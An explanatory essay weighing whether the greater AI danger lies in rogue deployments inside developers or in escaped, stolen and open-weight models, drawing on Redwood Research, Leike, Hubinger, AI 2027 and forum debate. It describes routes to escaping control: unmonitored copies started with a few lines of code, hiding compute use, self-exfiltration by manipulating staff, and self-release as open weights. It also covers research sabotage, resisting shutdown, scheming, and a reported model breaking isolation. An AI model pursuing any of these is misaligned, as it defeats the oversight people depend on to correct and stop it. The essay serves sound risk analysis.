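# Where the main danger from advanced AI lies: inside the developer, or in escaped and open-weight models

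## The places where a dangerous AI could run

Advanced AI systems are mostly large neural networks that a small number of companies train and run in data centres. Some researchers think such a system could cause a catastrophe within years, for example by helping to build weapons or by gaining power that people cannot take back. They disagree about where the system would be running at the time. Some worry most about AIs that do research inside the leading companies, with access to code, hardware and the training of their own successors. Others worry most about models that escape, are stolen or are openly released, and then run where no developer can stop them.

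Many people worry about both dangers, and the dispute is mostly over which to put first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of research priorities, notes both that released models spread irreversibly across borders and that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight.

### Weights, compute and permissions

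The *weights* of a model are the numbers that training adjusts, using large amounts of text and practice tasks, to improve the model's outputs. They are stored in a file. At one byte per number, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, copy it, or train it further, and a modest amount of further training ("fine-tuning") can remove the refusals that the developer built in. A thief can steal the weights by copying the file, which leaves the original in place.

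*Inference compute* is the hardware time a trained model needs to run. A terabyte of weights fits on one disk, but for the model to answer at a useful speed, the weights have to be in the fast memory of specialised chips. Holding the weights alone takes thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. More chips allow more copies to run at once. If an AI copies its weights to a disk but has no chips to run them on, the copy can't do anything.

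*Permissions* matter because a model by itself only produces output. It becomes an *agent* when a surrounding program (a "scaffold") repeatedly runs the commands in that output on a computer and feeds the results back to the model. Permissions are what the program and the accounts it uses allow those commands to do, such as read a code repository, spend money, start a training run, or open the file that holds the weights. Staff grant permissions, but an agent can also gain ones that nobody granted, for instance by finding a password or exploiting a bug. Security engineers call this privilege escalation.

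An AI can have some of these without the others. A customer's agent might hold the passwords to a company's bank account but have no way to read its own weights. An agent inside an AI company might be able to read the weights but have only a few chips to run them on.

### Five situations

In authorised internal use, or *internal deployment*, a company runs a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use that model. The model writes code, runs experiments and checks the work of other models. Internal deployment is no longer the minor matter it was when models were weak research assistants. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The report estimated that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly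 because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Authorised models may also run without a person watching. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that agents now do too much, too fast, for detailed human supervision to be possible in many cases, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

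A *rogue internal deployment* runs on the developer's own hardware, outside the developer's safety measures. Suppose an agent is fine-tuning a model on a machine that holds the agent's own weights. It writes a short program that loads those weights and starts a second agent. The weights never leave the developer's hardware, but the monitoring software has no record of the second agent.

With a *hosted model*, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and outsiders send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. It can also block legitimate users by mistake. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, were investigating a break-in and tried to use hosted models to analyse the attack logs. The providers' filters blocked them because they could not distinguish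 a defender from an attacker. According to the company's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, the staff then analysed the logs with GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on their own machines.

GLM-5.2 is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone may download, run and alter its weights. This helped the defenders here, and it helps everyone else equally. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, stresses that once a developer has released one, nobody can recall or contain it.

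A model can also end up on hardware that the developer does not control through theft or escape. A thief may steal the weights, or the AI may copy them out itself, which is called *self-exfiltration*. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that developers should test for this ability. Either way, the result is a *rogue external deployment*. If the AI then obtains money and hardware and starts further copies without human help, that is *autonomous replication*. Escape does not guarantee replication, because the AI still needs to obtain chips to run the copies.

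| Situation | Who holds the weights | Whose hardware | What access the AI has | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised internal use | The developer | The developer's, owned or rented | Whatever staff grant: often code and experiments, sometimes training runs and weights | The developer |
| Rogue internal deployment | The developer | The developer's, without its approval | Whatever the unauthorised copy starts with, plus anything it gains by escalation | The developer, once it notices |
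| Hosted public model | The developer | The developer's or its cloud provider's | The tools, files and accounts that a customer connects | The developer for everyone; a customer for its own use |
| Escaped or stolen model | The developer, and also the thief or the AI itself | The thief's, or machines that the AI rents or hijacks | No privileged access inside the developer; elsewhere, whatever a thief supplies or the AI obtains | The thief or the hardware's owner, if anyone finds it |
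| Open-weight model | Anyone who downloads them | The user's, or a cloud provider's | Whatever the user connects | Each operator for its own copy; nobody for all copies |

The last column applies only once somebody has noticed the problem. A developer that suspects a rogue copy in its data centre but cannot find it may have to turn everything off. This is expensive, but it works because the developer knows where the data centre is. An open-weight model is hard to shut down because it has many operators, any of whom may refuse to stop.

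A system can also move between rows. The fine-tuning agent above started out in authorised use, and a rogue internal copy with enough permissions might later try to escape from the developer.

### Rogue deployments and who could start them

The term *rogue deployment* comes from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work safely out of AIs that may be working against their developers. Buck Shlegeris defined it in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024) as "a deployment of your model where the safety measures are absent". Safety measures are whatever the developer applies to every use of the model, including use by its own staff. Examples include having a weaker but more trusted model review the stronger one's actions, and protecting the weights from being copied.

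On this definition, some catastrophes happen in two steps. First, something goes wrong while the safety measures are in place, and an unmonitored copy starts running. That copy then causes the catastrophe. Shlegeris uses "catastrophe" only for the final harm, such as a war or a seizure of power. An escape from a data centre does not count as one, but after an escape a catastrophe becomes likely and much harder to prevent.

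Shlegeris separates the steps because they differ so much in difficulty. Gaining power on a global scale is hard for anyone, and an AI that is not wildly smarter than people would need many actions to do it, each of which gives a monitor a chance to catch it. Starting an unmonitored copy can be easy. He estimates that an AI with access to the weights might need only about twenty lines of Python. The copy could then take the many suspicious actions without being watched. By his account, ten chips for one hour would be enough for it to take thousands of consecutive actions in search of a more lasting foothold. At the other extreme, he imagines an AI that has taken over the data centre so thoroughly that it uses most of the chips without anyone noticing.

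How easy the step is depends on how a company arranges its work. If research agents only query a model through a controlled interface, they never access the weights, and the twenty lines are useless. Shlegeris thinks rogue internal deployment is probably a big problem if AIs do lots of research with direct access to weights, but he leaves open whether they need that access.

The argument is weakest for *research sabotage*, in which an AI deliberately spoils or biases the research or code it produces. An AI that helps to train its successor might corrupt the training data in a handful of actions and leave the hard work to the successor. It could do this without a rogue deployment, while every safety measure was running. Shlegeris calls this the most compelling case he has heard for a catastrophe that takes few actions. So a company that ruled out every unmonitored copy would still have to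 ask whether it could trust its monitored copies' work.

Open-weight models fit the definition of "rogue" awkwardly. A downloaded copy technically meets it, because the copy runs without the developer's measures from the start. But nobody has to get past those measures to run it, so the first of the two steps never happens. The term is clearer if it covers only unauthorised internal copies, escapes and thefts.

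An AI could start a rogue deployment itself if it is *scheming*, that is, pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. It could hack the data centre it runs in or copy itself out. An insider could also start one. An employee with fine-tuning privileges could make a private copy, remove its safety training, add dangerous data that the company had withheld, and run it unmonitored. A spy could steal the weights. Shlegeris also includes senior leaders who want the model for a power struggle, and people who skip a safety step out of laziness or incompetence.

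The last kind of actor is an outside attacker, whose most obvious crime would be stealing the weights. An attacker who breaks in but cannot get so large a file out could instead run the model on the developer's computers and take only the answers. Shlegeris compares this to a hacker who finds a secret signing key, leaves it on the machine, and uses it there to sign whatever messages he needs. In the table this counts as a rogue internal deployment, though the attacker may be on another continent. The actors can also work together, as a spy inside the company and attackers outside it very likely would.

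### Where an AI runs and where it acts

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that where an AI does damage is a poor guide to where it is running. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had got in, but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In the statement that Willison quoted, the company could not say whether the attacker was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. The model got around its network isolation during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had started without the full safeguards of its public products.

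By the table's categories, this was authorised internal use that went badly wrong, though the harm was to somebody else's servers. A list of AI attacks sorted by victim would put it under "outside". But who could have prevented or stopped it depends on where the model ran.

### Loss of control and misuse

*Loss of control* means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Misuse* is harm done by a person using an AI as a tool. In its chapter on risks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts loss of control in the section on malfunctions, and puts cyberattacks and biological weapons in the section on malicious use.

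Loss of control and misuse can each happen inside or outside the company, so they correspond only loosely to the two places. An employee who runs a private copy to blackmail a rival is misusing a model inside the company. If someone outside strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and tells it to earn money and copy itself, that misuse becomes loss of control once the model stops obeying.

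The distinction matters because the two camps can easily end up arguing about different harms. Criminals may well use open-weight models, but that does not address the fear of an AI that nobody directs. To compare places fairly, a writer has to consider the same kind of harm in each, or say openly that they are adding different kinds together.

### What "main danger" could mean

The "main danger" could mean at least four things: the most likely harm, the most severe, the hardest to reverse, or the one most worth extra effort. These can be different harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the more likely harm, A, has a 30% chance of happening and would do 1 unit of damage, while the more severe harm, B, has a 1% chance and would do 100 units. Multiplying probability by damage gives an expected damage of 0.3 units for A and 1 for B, so B looks like the bigger problem overall. But suppose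 the same extra budget could cut either A's probability to 10% or B's to 0.9%. Spending it on A would reduce expected damage by 0.2 units, and spending it on B would reduce it by 0.1, so the money should go to A even though B's expected damage is larger.

The places where a dangerous AI could run also rank differently depending on how danger is measured. Everyday misuse is a strong candidate for the most likely danger, because so many people can run hosted and open-weight models, but its likelihood is a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe. *Beyond the Binary* noted in February 2026 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, and warned against reading this as evidence of safety.

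There is an obvious case that a rogue copy inside a leading company is the most severe danger, since it is close to the training of the next model and to more chips than an escaped copy could easily rent. Open release is the clearest example of a step that nobody can reverse. But harm inside a company could also be permanent, because if an AI sabotaged its successor's training and nobody found out, nobody would try to undo it.

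Where extra effort is most useful depends on which risks are already easy to reduce and on who is making the effort. Shlegeris suspects that rogue internal deployment is the bigger problem mostly because he is optimistic about simple ways to keep weights from leaving, so his claim is about the risk that remains after those simple measures. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, also put rogue internal deployments first in a list of what a developer should work on. A developer can change how its own data centre is run but can do very little about a model that another company has released. A government deciding whether to regulate such releases, or how to defend hospitals and power grids against models already in circulation, could accept Greenblatt's reasoning and still spend its money on other threats.

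## The case that AI inside the developer is the greater danger

Shlegeris and Greenblatt both worry more about an unmonitored AI inside the developer than about one that has escaped. In 2024, Shlegeris argued mainly that companies could fairly easily keep the weights from leaving. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in March 2025, argued that an unmonitored AI on the developer's own hardware would probably have far more chips than an escaped one, and could interfere with whatever else the company was running. Either argument could fail without the other. If weights turned out to be easy to steal, escapes would be more common than Shlegeris expected, but each escaped copy would still be short of chips.

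### From work to chips

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Unless an AI is vastly more capable than people, a catastrophe takes it a great deal of work, and somebody would probably stop it if the usual checks were in place.
2. An AI running unchecked in its developer's data centre has far more chips within reach than one that has escaped.
3. The developer also trains its next model and does its safety research in that data centre, so an AI there can weaken the defences against itself and its successors.

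The claim about work rests on the routes to power that *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* lists: amassing wealth, building weapons and gaining mass influence. All of these are hard, even for people with money, followers and years to spend. They would also be hard for an AI of roughly human ability, though it could make up for this by running thousands of copies at once, day and night. The number of copies therefore matters a lot, and it depends on chips.

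Greenblatt's worst case is an AI that secretly uses a large share of the company's compute ("e.g. 25%") and can also alter any program running in the data centre. It could use the compute to work on new biological weapons, better cyberattacks, plans for gaining power, or its own AI research. By altering programs, it could corrupt the results of the company's safety research or sabotage the safety techniques that staff apply to the next model. The company's managers would still give instructions, but the AI would decide whether and how they were carried out. Greenblatt considers this nearly as bad as a problem can get.

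An escaped AI lacks that access and faces competitors. The developer still has the same model and can run it on many more chips, and other companies may have models about as good. Greenblatt expects these rivals to outpace the escaped AI in AI research and in other fields. A rogue AI inside the developer would be using its main rival's hardware and could also slow that rival down.

Companies already give AIs the kind of work and access that Greenblatt's argument is about. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes how existing Claude models help build future ones by generating training data, writing research code, monitoring other AI agents on the company's systems and assessing whether newly trained models are safe. Anthropic says that, in the worst case, a model might deliberately put bugs in code or design flawed experiments, which might make the next generation less safe. None of this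 shows that a Claude model has tried to do so.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the comparison easier to see. An *accelerator* is a specialised chip for running and training large models. The number of copies that an AI can run is

copies = accelerators available / accelerators per copy.

We assume that each copy runs on eight accelerators, which would be enough for a model with a terabyte of weights if each had somewhat more than 125 gigabytes of memory.

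| Situation (all figures illustrative) | Accelerators in total | Share running copies out of control | Accelerators used | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue internal deployment | 100,000 | 25% | 25,000 | 3,125 |
| Escaped model | 500 | 100% | 500 | 62 |
| Open-weight model, worldwide | 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 250 |

The rogue AI inside the company runs 50 times as many copies as the escaped one, and 12.5 times as many as all the out-of-control copies of the open-weight model together. One loaded copy can usually work on several tasks at once, but that would raise all three totals by about the same factor.

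This result depends mostly on the assumption that the AI can hide its use of 25% of the cluster. Greenblatt offered that figure as an example of a large share, not as an estimate of what an AI could get away with. If the hidden share falls to 2%, the internal AI runs 250 copies, the same as the open-weight model. At 0.5%, it runs about as many as the escaped model. With only ten chips, the kind of small start Shlegeris describes, it runs a single copy, far fewer than either of the others. The argument that the internal AI is more dangerous because of compute therefore assumes that an AI could hide its use of more than about 2% of a large cluster, or that it could start smaller and grow.

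The ranking can also change if escaped or open-weight models catch up with the AI inside the developer. An escaped model would need 25,000 accelerators to do so, which means between five and six doublings of its hardware. For open-weight models, the share of copies out of control would have to rise from 1% to 12.5%.

The amount of work a rogue AI does depends on how long it runs as much as on how many chips it has, so a large deployment that the company notices quickly may do less than a small one that nobody can stop. Suppose the company discovers the rogue AI and switches it off after one day, when it has done 3,125 copy-days of work. The escaped model, with its 62 copies, passes that total after 51 days if nobody finds it, and the 250 open-weight copies pass it after 13 days.

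The count leaves out some important differences. The 250 open-weight copies would probably belong to many people with different aims, so they wouldn't work toward one goal, whereas copies of a single model inside a company might well share an aim. The internal copies might also be of a newer and more capable model than any available outside. The largest omission is privileged access, because one copy that can alter the training of the next model may be more useful to a rogue AI than a thousand copies that can't.

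### Sabotage by an AI that breaks no rules

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher giving his own views and not the company's, makes a case that doesn't depend on hidden chips for placing the main danger inside the developer. In *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, he considers AIs that are about as capable as people and already changing the world a good deal, but not yet *superintelligent*, meaning far beyond people at nearly everything. He thinks most of the direct risk of a takeover comes from their more capable successors. But if a superintelligent AI did take over, he thinks people looking back would probably find that things had gone wrong earlier.

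Hubinger holds this view because he expects AIs to take over most *alignment research* from people at around the human level of ability. This is the work of making AIs pursue the aims that their developers intend. If the AIs do it badly on purpose, every later generation of AIs will depend on bad work.

He illustrates this with a fictional company called MAGMA, whose model runs experiments. Staff must approve each of the model's actions in advance. Training has given the model an unintended aim, which it tries to preserve in its successors. The company then assigns the model the experiments that would reveal the problem, and the model skews the results. Staff catch some of the errors but assume they are like the occasional mistakes the model has always made.

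Nothing in this story counts as a rogue deployment. The model never makes an unauthorised copy or takes a password, and it carries out the sabotage entirely on chips that the company pays for and has assigned to it. In the terms of the worked example, its hidden share of the cluster is zero.

This scenario requires a lot of the model. It has to form a good plan and follow it consistently across many copies, which may be unable to communicate with one another. It has to recognise when its work could affect its own future. It also has to judge which actions would look suspicious, and pass up many chances as a result. A model that can do only some of these things would probably leave evidence of what it was doing.

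Hubinger wrote his post as a follow-up to sabotage tests that he and colleagues had published. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's article on those tests, *Safeguarding the future*, reports that sabotage by the models of that time looked like a limited risk under basic oversight. Hubinger did not take much comfort from this about the future, because he was thinking of AIs whose abilities would go beyond even a perfect score on the tests. In newer tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no case in which a model began sabotaging research unprompted. But when earlier steps in the work had already started to undermine the research, Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. Continuing sabotage that is already under way is very different from keeping up a secret plan for months, but these results make it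 harder to dismiss the idea that a model would ever knowingly do damaging research work.

One commenter under Hubinger's post thought that an attempt at sabotage would more likely fail and alert everybody than succeed the first time. Hubinger accepts part of this objection. He thinks a company could probably recover from any single instance of sabotage as long as evidence of it came to light. His argument therefore depends on the sabotage going unrecognised for a long time, or at least until the company has relied on the sabotaged work to train a more capable model.

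Sabotage can also happen outside AI companies. In Hubinger's other scenario, the model works as an assistant throughout the US government, and its copies cooperate to pass secrets to China. That model is used outside the developer, though with official permission. It is dangerous because people rely on it for important work, and they could come to rely on a model in a ministry or a bank in the same way. The developer differs because its most important work includes making the next model. A flaw that an AI passed on to a widely used successor would reach every bank, ministry and laboratory that used the successor, whereas an AI that corrupted a bank's accounts would affect one bank.

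### An AI with no reason to leave

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, a company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to help build the next. By June 2027 it uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, which write and test code, and 25% for experiments. Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. Even so, a shortage of compute for experiments holds the research back. An escaped AI with enough chips to run some copies of itself might likewise lack the chips to test its ideas.

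Agent-4 has its own aims and wants its successor, Agent-5, to serve them instead of OpenBrain's. As long as Agent-4 seems trustworthy, OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility, including for the company's cybersecurity and the design of Agent-5. Agent-4 does not try to escape, because that would mean giving up a position in which it is about to get what it wants.

In AI 2027, Chinese agents also steal the weights of the earlier Agent-2, and a Chinese company called DeepCent uses them. But DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's speed, mainly because it has about half the compute. AI 2027 thus treats stolen weights much as Greenblatt does, as valuable but limited by the chips available to run them.

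OpenBrain's staff eventually find several pieces of circumstantial evidence against Agent-4, but no proof. In one of the two endings, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's purposes, and over the following year people lose control. In the other ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and people stay in charge.

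A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not how likely it is. AI 2027 acknowledges this, comparing guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than the best people to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. It describes as very plausible an outcome in which Agent-4 is never caught, and it expresses doubts about Agent-4's decision to stay. A footnote explains that escape seemed a bad strategy because people would eventually notice it, then lists three reasons why an AI might try it anyway. The AI might find it too difficult to make a successor share its aims. It might expect a company in a race to respond only hastily and ineffectively, so that getting caught would do it little harm. And outside the data centre it could move quickly and aggressively, because it would no longer need people's approval.

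How hard it is for an AI to control its successor seems to deserve the most attention. In the story, people fail to give Agent-4 the aims they intended, but Agent-4 succeeds in giving Agent-5 the aims it wants. If Agent-4 had failed too, each new generation would have been a rival that might replace it, and escape would have looked more attractive.

### Whether a catastrophe needs so much work

Commenters on Shlegeris's post challenged its starting point. One gave an argument that would make rogue deployments all-important. If every catastrophe takes an enormous amount of skilled work, the AI must do that work either under the developer's safety measures or in a rogue deployment. The developer is then safe if it rules out rogue deployments and would notice that much harmful work in approved use.

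The commenter accepted this for harms that any outsider could attempt, such as starting a pandemic. Those must be difficult, because malicious people exist and the world has survived. But the reasoning fails for an AI with an insider's position. It could hide a weakness in the code or data used to build a later model, or argue persuasively for a safety plan it knew was flawed. The later model might then do the harm with full authorisation, if the developer had relaxed its checks because it believed the model was trustworthy.

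A commenter in the thread agreed that the distinction between rogue and other deployments would be more useful if the full argument worked, but thought it was useful anyway. The post had never claimed that approved use was safe, and it discussed subtle manipulation as a danger. The objector conceded that the insider routes might also be hard, but saw no general reason why they must be.

If the objector is right, hidden compute matters less than Greenblatt's worst case suggests, because an AI could do lasting damage with very few chips. But the case for worrying about AI inside the developer gets stronger, because the shortcuts all depend on access to the developer. An escaped AI could influence the next model only from outside, for instance by publishing text that developers might train on.

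A company may have time to respond even when an AI needs only a few actions to cause serious harm. A commenter on Greenblatt's post gave the example of an AI that produces a batch of bad training data. The batch could do terrible harm, but only once the company trains a model on it, so staff have a chance to find the problem first. Greenblatt thinks most sabotage would require an AI to misbehave across many actions. He expects the exceptions to be rare, critical pieces of work that a company could identify in advance and examine more closely.

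The premise about work also weakens as AIs become more capable. Shlegeris limits it to AIs that are not wildly more creative and intelligent than people. A far more capable AI might need only a few actions to cause a catastrophe, and then 62 copies could be as dangerous as 3,125. Greenblatt accepts that a sufficiently capable escaped AI could be lethal if attack is much easier than defence, or if the world has spent too little on defending itself. The compute argument is therefore strongest for the first AIs that could cause a catastrophe.

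### How much compute an AI could hide

Data-centre hardware is expensive, and researchers compete for it. If a quarter of a cluster stopped doing useful work, many researchers would find their experiments delayed and ask why. Greenblatt raises this question and answers that hidden use on this scale is most plausible once AIs do most AI research with little human direction. By then, people may have only a rough idea of what most of the chips are doing. The AIs would also be faster and better coordinated than the people trying to check their reports of how the chips are used.

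He returns to the point in an interview, *The 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*. He describes a danger that arises after a company has handed its work over to AIs and is still trying to oversee them. The AIs write so much, and events move so quickly, that some of the AIs might use a lot of compute without anyone knowing.

Even with that condition, he called the viability of rogue internal deployments "quite unclear", whether AIs or people ran them, and wanted security experts to study it. He was more confident that wildly superhuman AIs could manage them, at least if the defences were not superhuman too. Large hidden deployments become more plausible as AIs become more capable, but the most capable AIs would also have the least need for all those chips. The argument is therefore strongest for a middle period, of unknown length, when AIs run most of the research but still need a lot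 of compute to do serious harm.

There is some evidence about the small end of the range. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment (*Progress Report*, 2026). In the worked example, a deployment of a few dozen chips would come last. It would matter mainly if it could grow or reach something more valuable than chips.

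### Switching off a known data centre

A developer's ability to switch off its own data centre can restrain an AI even if the developer never does so. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-5 decides against an open coup because people could probably still shut it down. Instead, it spends months gaining influence within the existing political system, and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. Somebody could discover what it is doing during those months, although in the scenario nobody does in time.

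But an off switch only helps if people are willing to use it. The committee in *AI 2027* had a warning and the power to act on it, but six of its ten members preferred to keep their lead. An AI might also resist being switched off. In its January 2026 scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project revised one of its earlier assumptions and considered it plausible that an AI as capable and hostile as Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight". Switching off the machines would also not undo sabotage that had already spread to other models, or to safety research that other people relied on.

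Greenblatt's main concession is that an escaped AI could undermine a pause. If governments and companies agreed to stop developing more powerful AI for a few years, the agreement could cover a rogue AI inside a data centre but not an escaped one, which could keep improving during the pause. The responsible developers may then feel forced to start again. Greenblatt considers escape less threatening where there is little political will for a long pause. If a pause of more than five years looked likely, he might put preventing escapes ahead of getting useful work out of AIs.

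He adds that an escaped AI could seek a government's protection. A state with plenty of chips but no leading model of its own would have something to gain from protecting it, and the AI would no longer be limited to 500 accelerators. But one more escape would change less if the model's weights were already public or many groups had stolen them, because the escaped AI would be competing for money and hardware with everyone else running the same model for bad purposes.

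Looking back on his 2024 post, Shlegeris still considers its point very important and thinks that people underrated it at the time. However, he ranks rogue internal deployments as "probably more important to think about than self-exfiltration" specifically for someone trying to reduce the risk from a company's internal use of AI agents that may be misaligned. This ranking compares two things that an AI might do from inside a company. It doesn't cover a foreign intelligence service that steals the weights, or a company that publishes them on purpose.

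## The case that escaped and open-weight models are the greater danger

Once a model runs on hardware that its developer doesn't control, the developer can no longer correct it or switch it off. This loss of control is the starting point for people who worry most about escaped, stolen and open-weight models. Jan Leike set out the argument for escaped models in September 2023 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, where he called self-exfiltration "a key dangerous capability". He thought the key question about the risk from models with the wrong aims was whether a model was capable of self-exfiltration.

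Leike counts a model as under control if its developer can take it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. Such a model may still do harm, but the developer can stop it after noticing, which limits the harm. *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes his rule of thumb that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's own servers. If it runs elsewhere, the developer can contact whoever owns the machines, but the owner may not reply or may refuse to help.

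Until a model is able to escape, the developer's security can contain it whatever its aims are. Once it is able, it might still not try, but the developer needs good evidence that it won't make a serious attempt. Leike describes three ways a model could escape: it could persuade an employee to copy the weights, trick an employee into doing it, or exploit a flaw in the company's systems. None of these requires knowing how to design a weapon or train a new model. Once outside, the model would only have to set up stolen or open-source software for running models.

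Leike expected an escaped model's abilities to become outdated and its influence to shrink, because building better models takes a great many chips and world-class skill. The model might pay its cloud bills through crime, or somebody might steal it again. He thought this could cause a lot of chaos and harm without necessarily being catastrophic. That is a good reason for developers to guard their weights, but it doesn't show that escaped models are a greater danger than models inside the developer. To be the greater danger, an escaped model would have to stay dangerous after better models existed, or find far more hardware than Leike expected.

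An escaped AI would have difficulty finding hardware to run on. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos would need perhaps twenty or thirty of Nvidia's B300 chips. Few data centres could host it, and somebody would notice millions of dollars' worth of hardware in use. But people willingly spend that kind of money to run strong new open-weight models. An AI could therefore try to get its own weights published, perhaps under the name of an invented company. If this worked, its users would pay for the chips without knowing that they were hosting an escaped model. The AI would give up some control, since anyone who downloaded the weights could retrain them.

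### Weights that nobody can recall

Leike thought an escape would probably be impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to find. A leak is probably irreversible for the same reason. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of a Llama model to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. Within a week, somebody had leaked them, and anyone could download them through the message board 4chan. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 LessWrong post, gives this example. Its author supports open-source software in general but thinks researchers neglect the risks of open models.

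A developer that deliberately releases a model's weights also gives up its means of supervising the model. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a 2025 talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that nobody can reliably monitor or moderate the copies from one place, and that users can trivially disable any external filter. Users can also fine-tune away the model's refusals, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* concludes that no developer can permanently align such a model against misuse or loss of control.

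A released model can also become more capable than it was when its developer tested it. Meta released Llama 3 405B in July 2024. In February 2025, researchers published s1, a set of about a thousand worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. A commenter on a 2025 post pointed out that anyone could now use these examples to train Llama 3 405B, extremely cheaply, to reason at length before it answers. Nobody could have tested for this when Meta decided to release the weights.

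The example made little practical difference, as the commenter acknowledged. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had meanwhile released R1, an open-weight model that already reasoned in this way and cost much less to run. But hidden ability would matter a great deal if companies stopped releasing models because of the danger. Suppose they stop on the day that a dangerous ability first appears in the best closed model, when the best open-weight model is twelve months behind. If later techniques improve the released model by as much as seven months of ordinary progress would, it stays short of the dangerous ability. If they add fourteen months' worth, the model gets there, although nobody has released anything new. (The numbers are invented.)

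The commenter therefore wanted to judge releases by training compute and *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rather than by what the model can do at the time. Another commenter doubted that policymakers would ever adopt perplexity as a measure, and asked how anyone could now ban Llama 3. A limit on training compute can keep future weights private, but it doesn't remove the copies people already have.

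### "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem"

In August 2024, the post's author visited the Constellation Research Center and asked several leading researchers why their work dealt almost entirely with models inside AI companies. Most of them worried much less about loss of control in open models. Their most common reason was that the best closed models would stay well ahead, so trouble would appear first inside an AI company and the world would have time to respond before open models could cause it too.

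The author calls this position "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem". Unlike Greenblatt's argument about compute, it depends on a warning and a response, and the post describes four ways these could fail. The author considers loss of control in open models at least as severe a risk as loss of control inside labs, and much harder to reduce. Even companies in a race would probably take some precautions, but some of the many people who run an open model will take none.

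A lab that saw signs of trouble might keep quiet. The author thought Anthropic had probably made the strongest disclosure promises of any lab. Yet in 2025 it promised only summaries of its tests and safeguards for deployed models, and made no such promise for models still in development. A commenter responded by demanding more transparency about how the largest companies use their computing power. That would help if companies or governments adopted it, but demanding it means accepting that outsiders can't rely on voluntary warnings.

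The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some evidence on both sides. OpenAI said publicly that its model was responsible, though the victim was already investigating by then. Outsiders still could not check whether the model had also copied itself somewhere else. The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* called this not all that likely, but wanted OpenAI to demonstrate that it hadn't happened. In the LessWrong discussion, *but have the weights left the server*, one reassuring argument assumed that OpenAI keeps its stored weights well separated from the machines that run its models, which outsiders cannot confirm.

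Even if a lab reported a problem, it might not convince anybody. By early 2025, experiments had shown leading models scheming and tampering with their own reward systems in artificial settings, and researchers disagreed about whether to worry. The post quotes Shlegeris, who had watched experts fail to agree even on the contents of a California AI bill. He doubted they would quickly agree on anything more confusing.

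One commenter proposed a line that people might be able to agree on: nobody should release a model capable of full autonomous replication. The commenter hoped this would leave enough margin before models could take over. But hidden ability makes the line hard to apply, because a model could be safely below it at release and above it two years later. A developer would have to estimate how much future techniques might add to a model's abilities, and stop releasing models at a correspondingly lower level.

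Other companies might keep releasing open-weight models even if one lab raised the alarm and everyone believed it. The post quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who argued that open models should be significantly safer against unintentional harm, including self-replication, because many people can examine them. In 2025, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba took similar positions. The author argues that, for the world as a whole, one powerful open model creates about as much risk of losing control as many would, so caution at most companies doesn't make up for one that publishes.

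A commenter who studies how developers can reduce the risk from misaligned AIs disagreed that the number of unsafe models settles the question. The commenter argued that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have controlled or aligned models. Those models can help defend everyone else against misaligned AIs, and can outcompete them in research and for money and hardware. On this view, the world can survive some uncontrolled AIs as long as stronger, safer ones oppose them.

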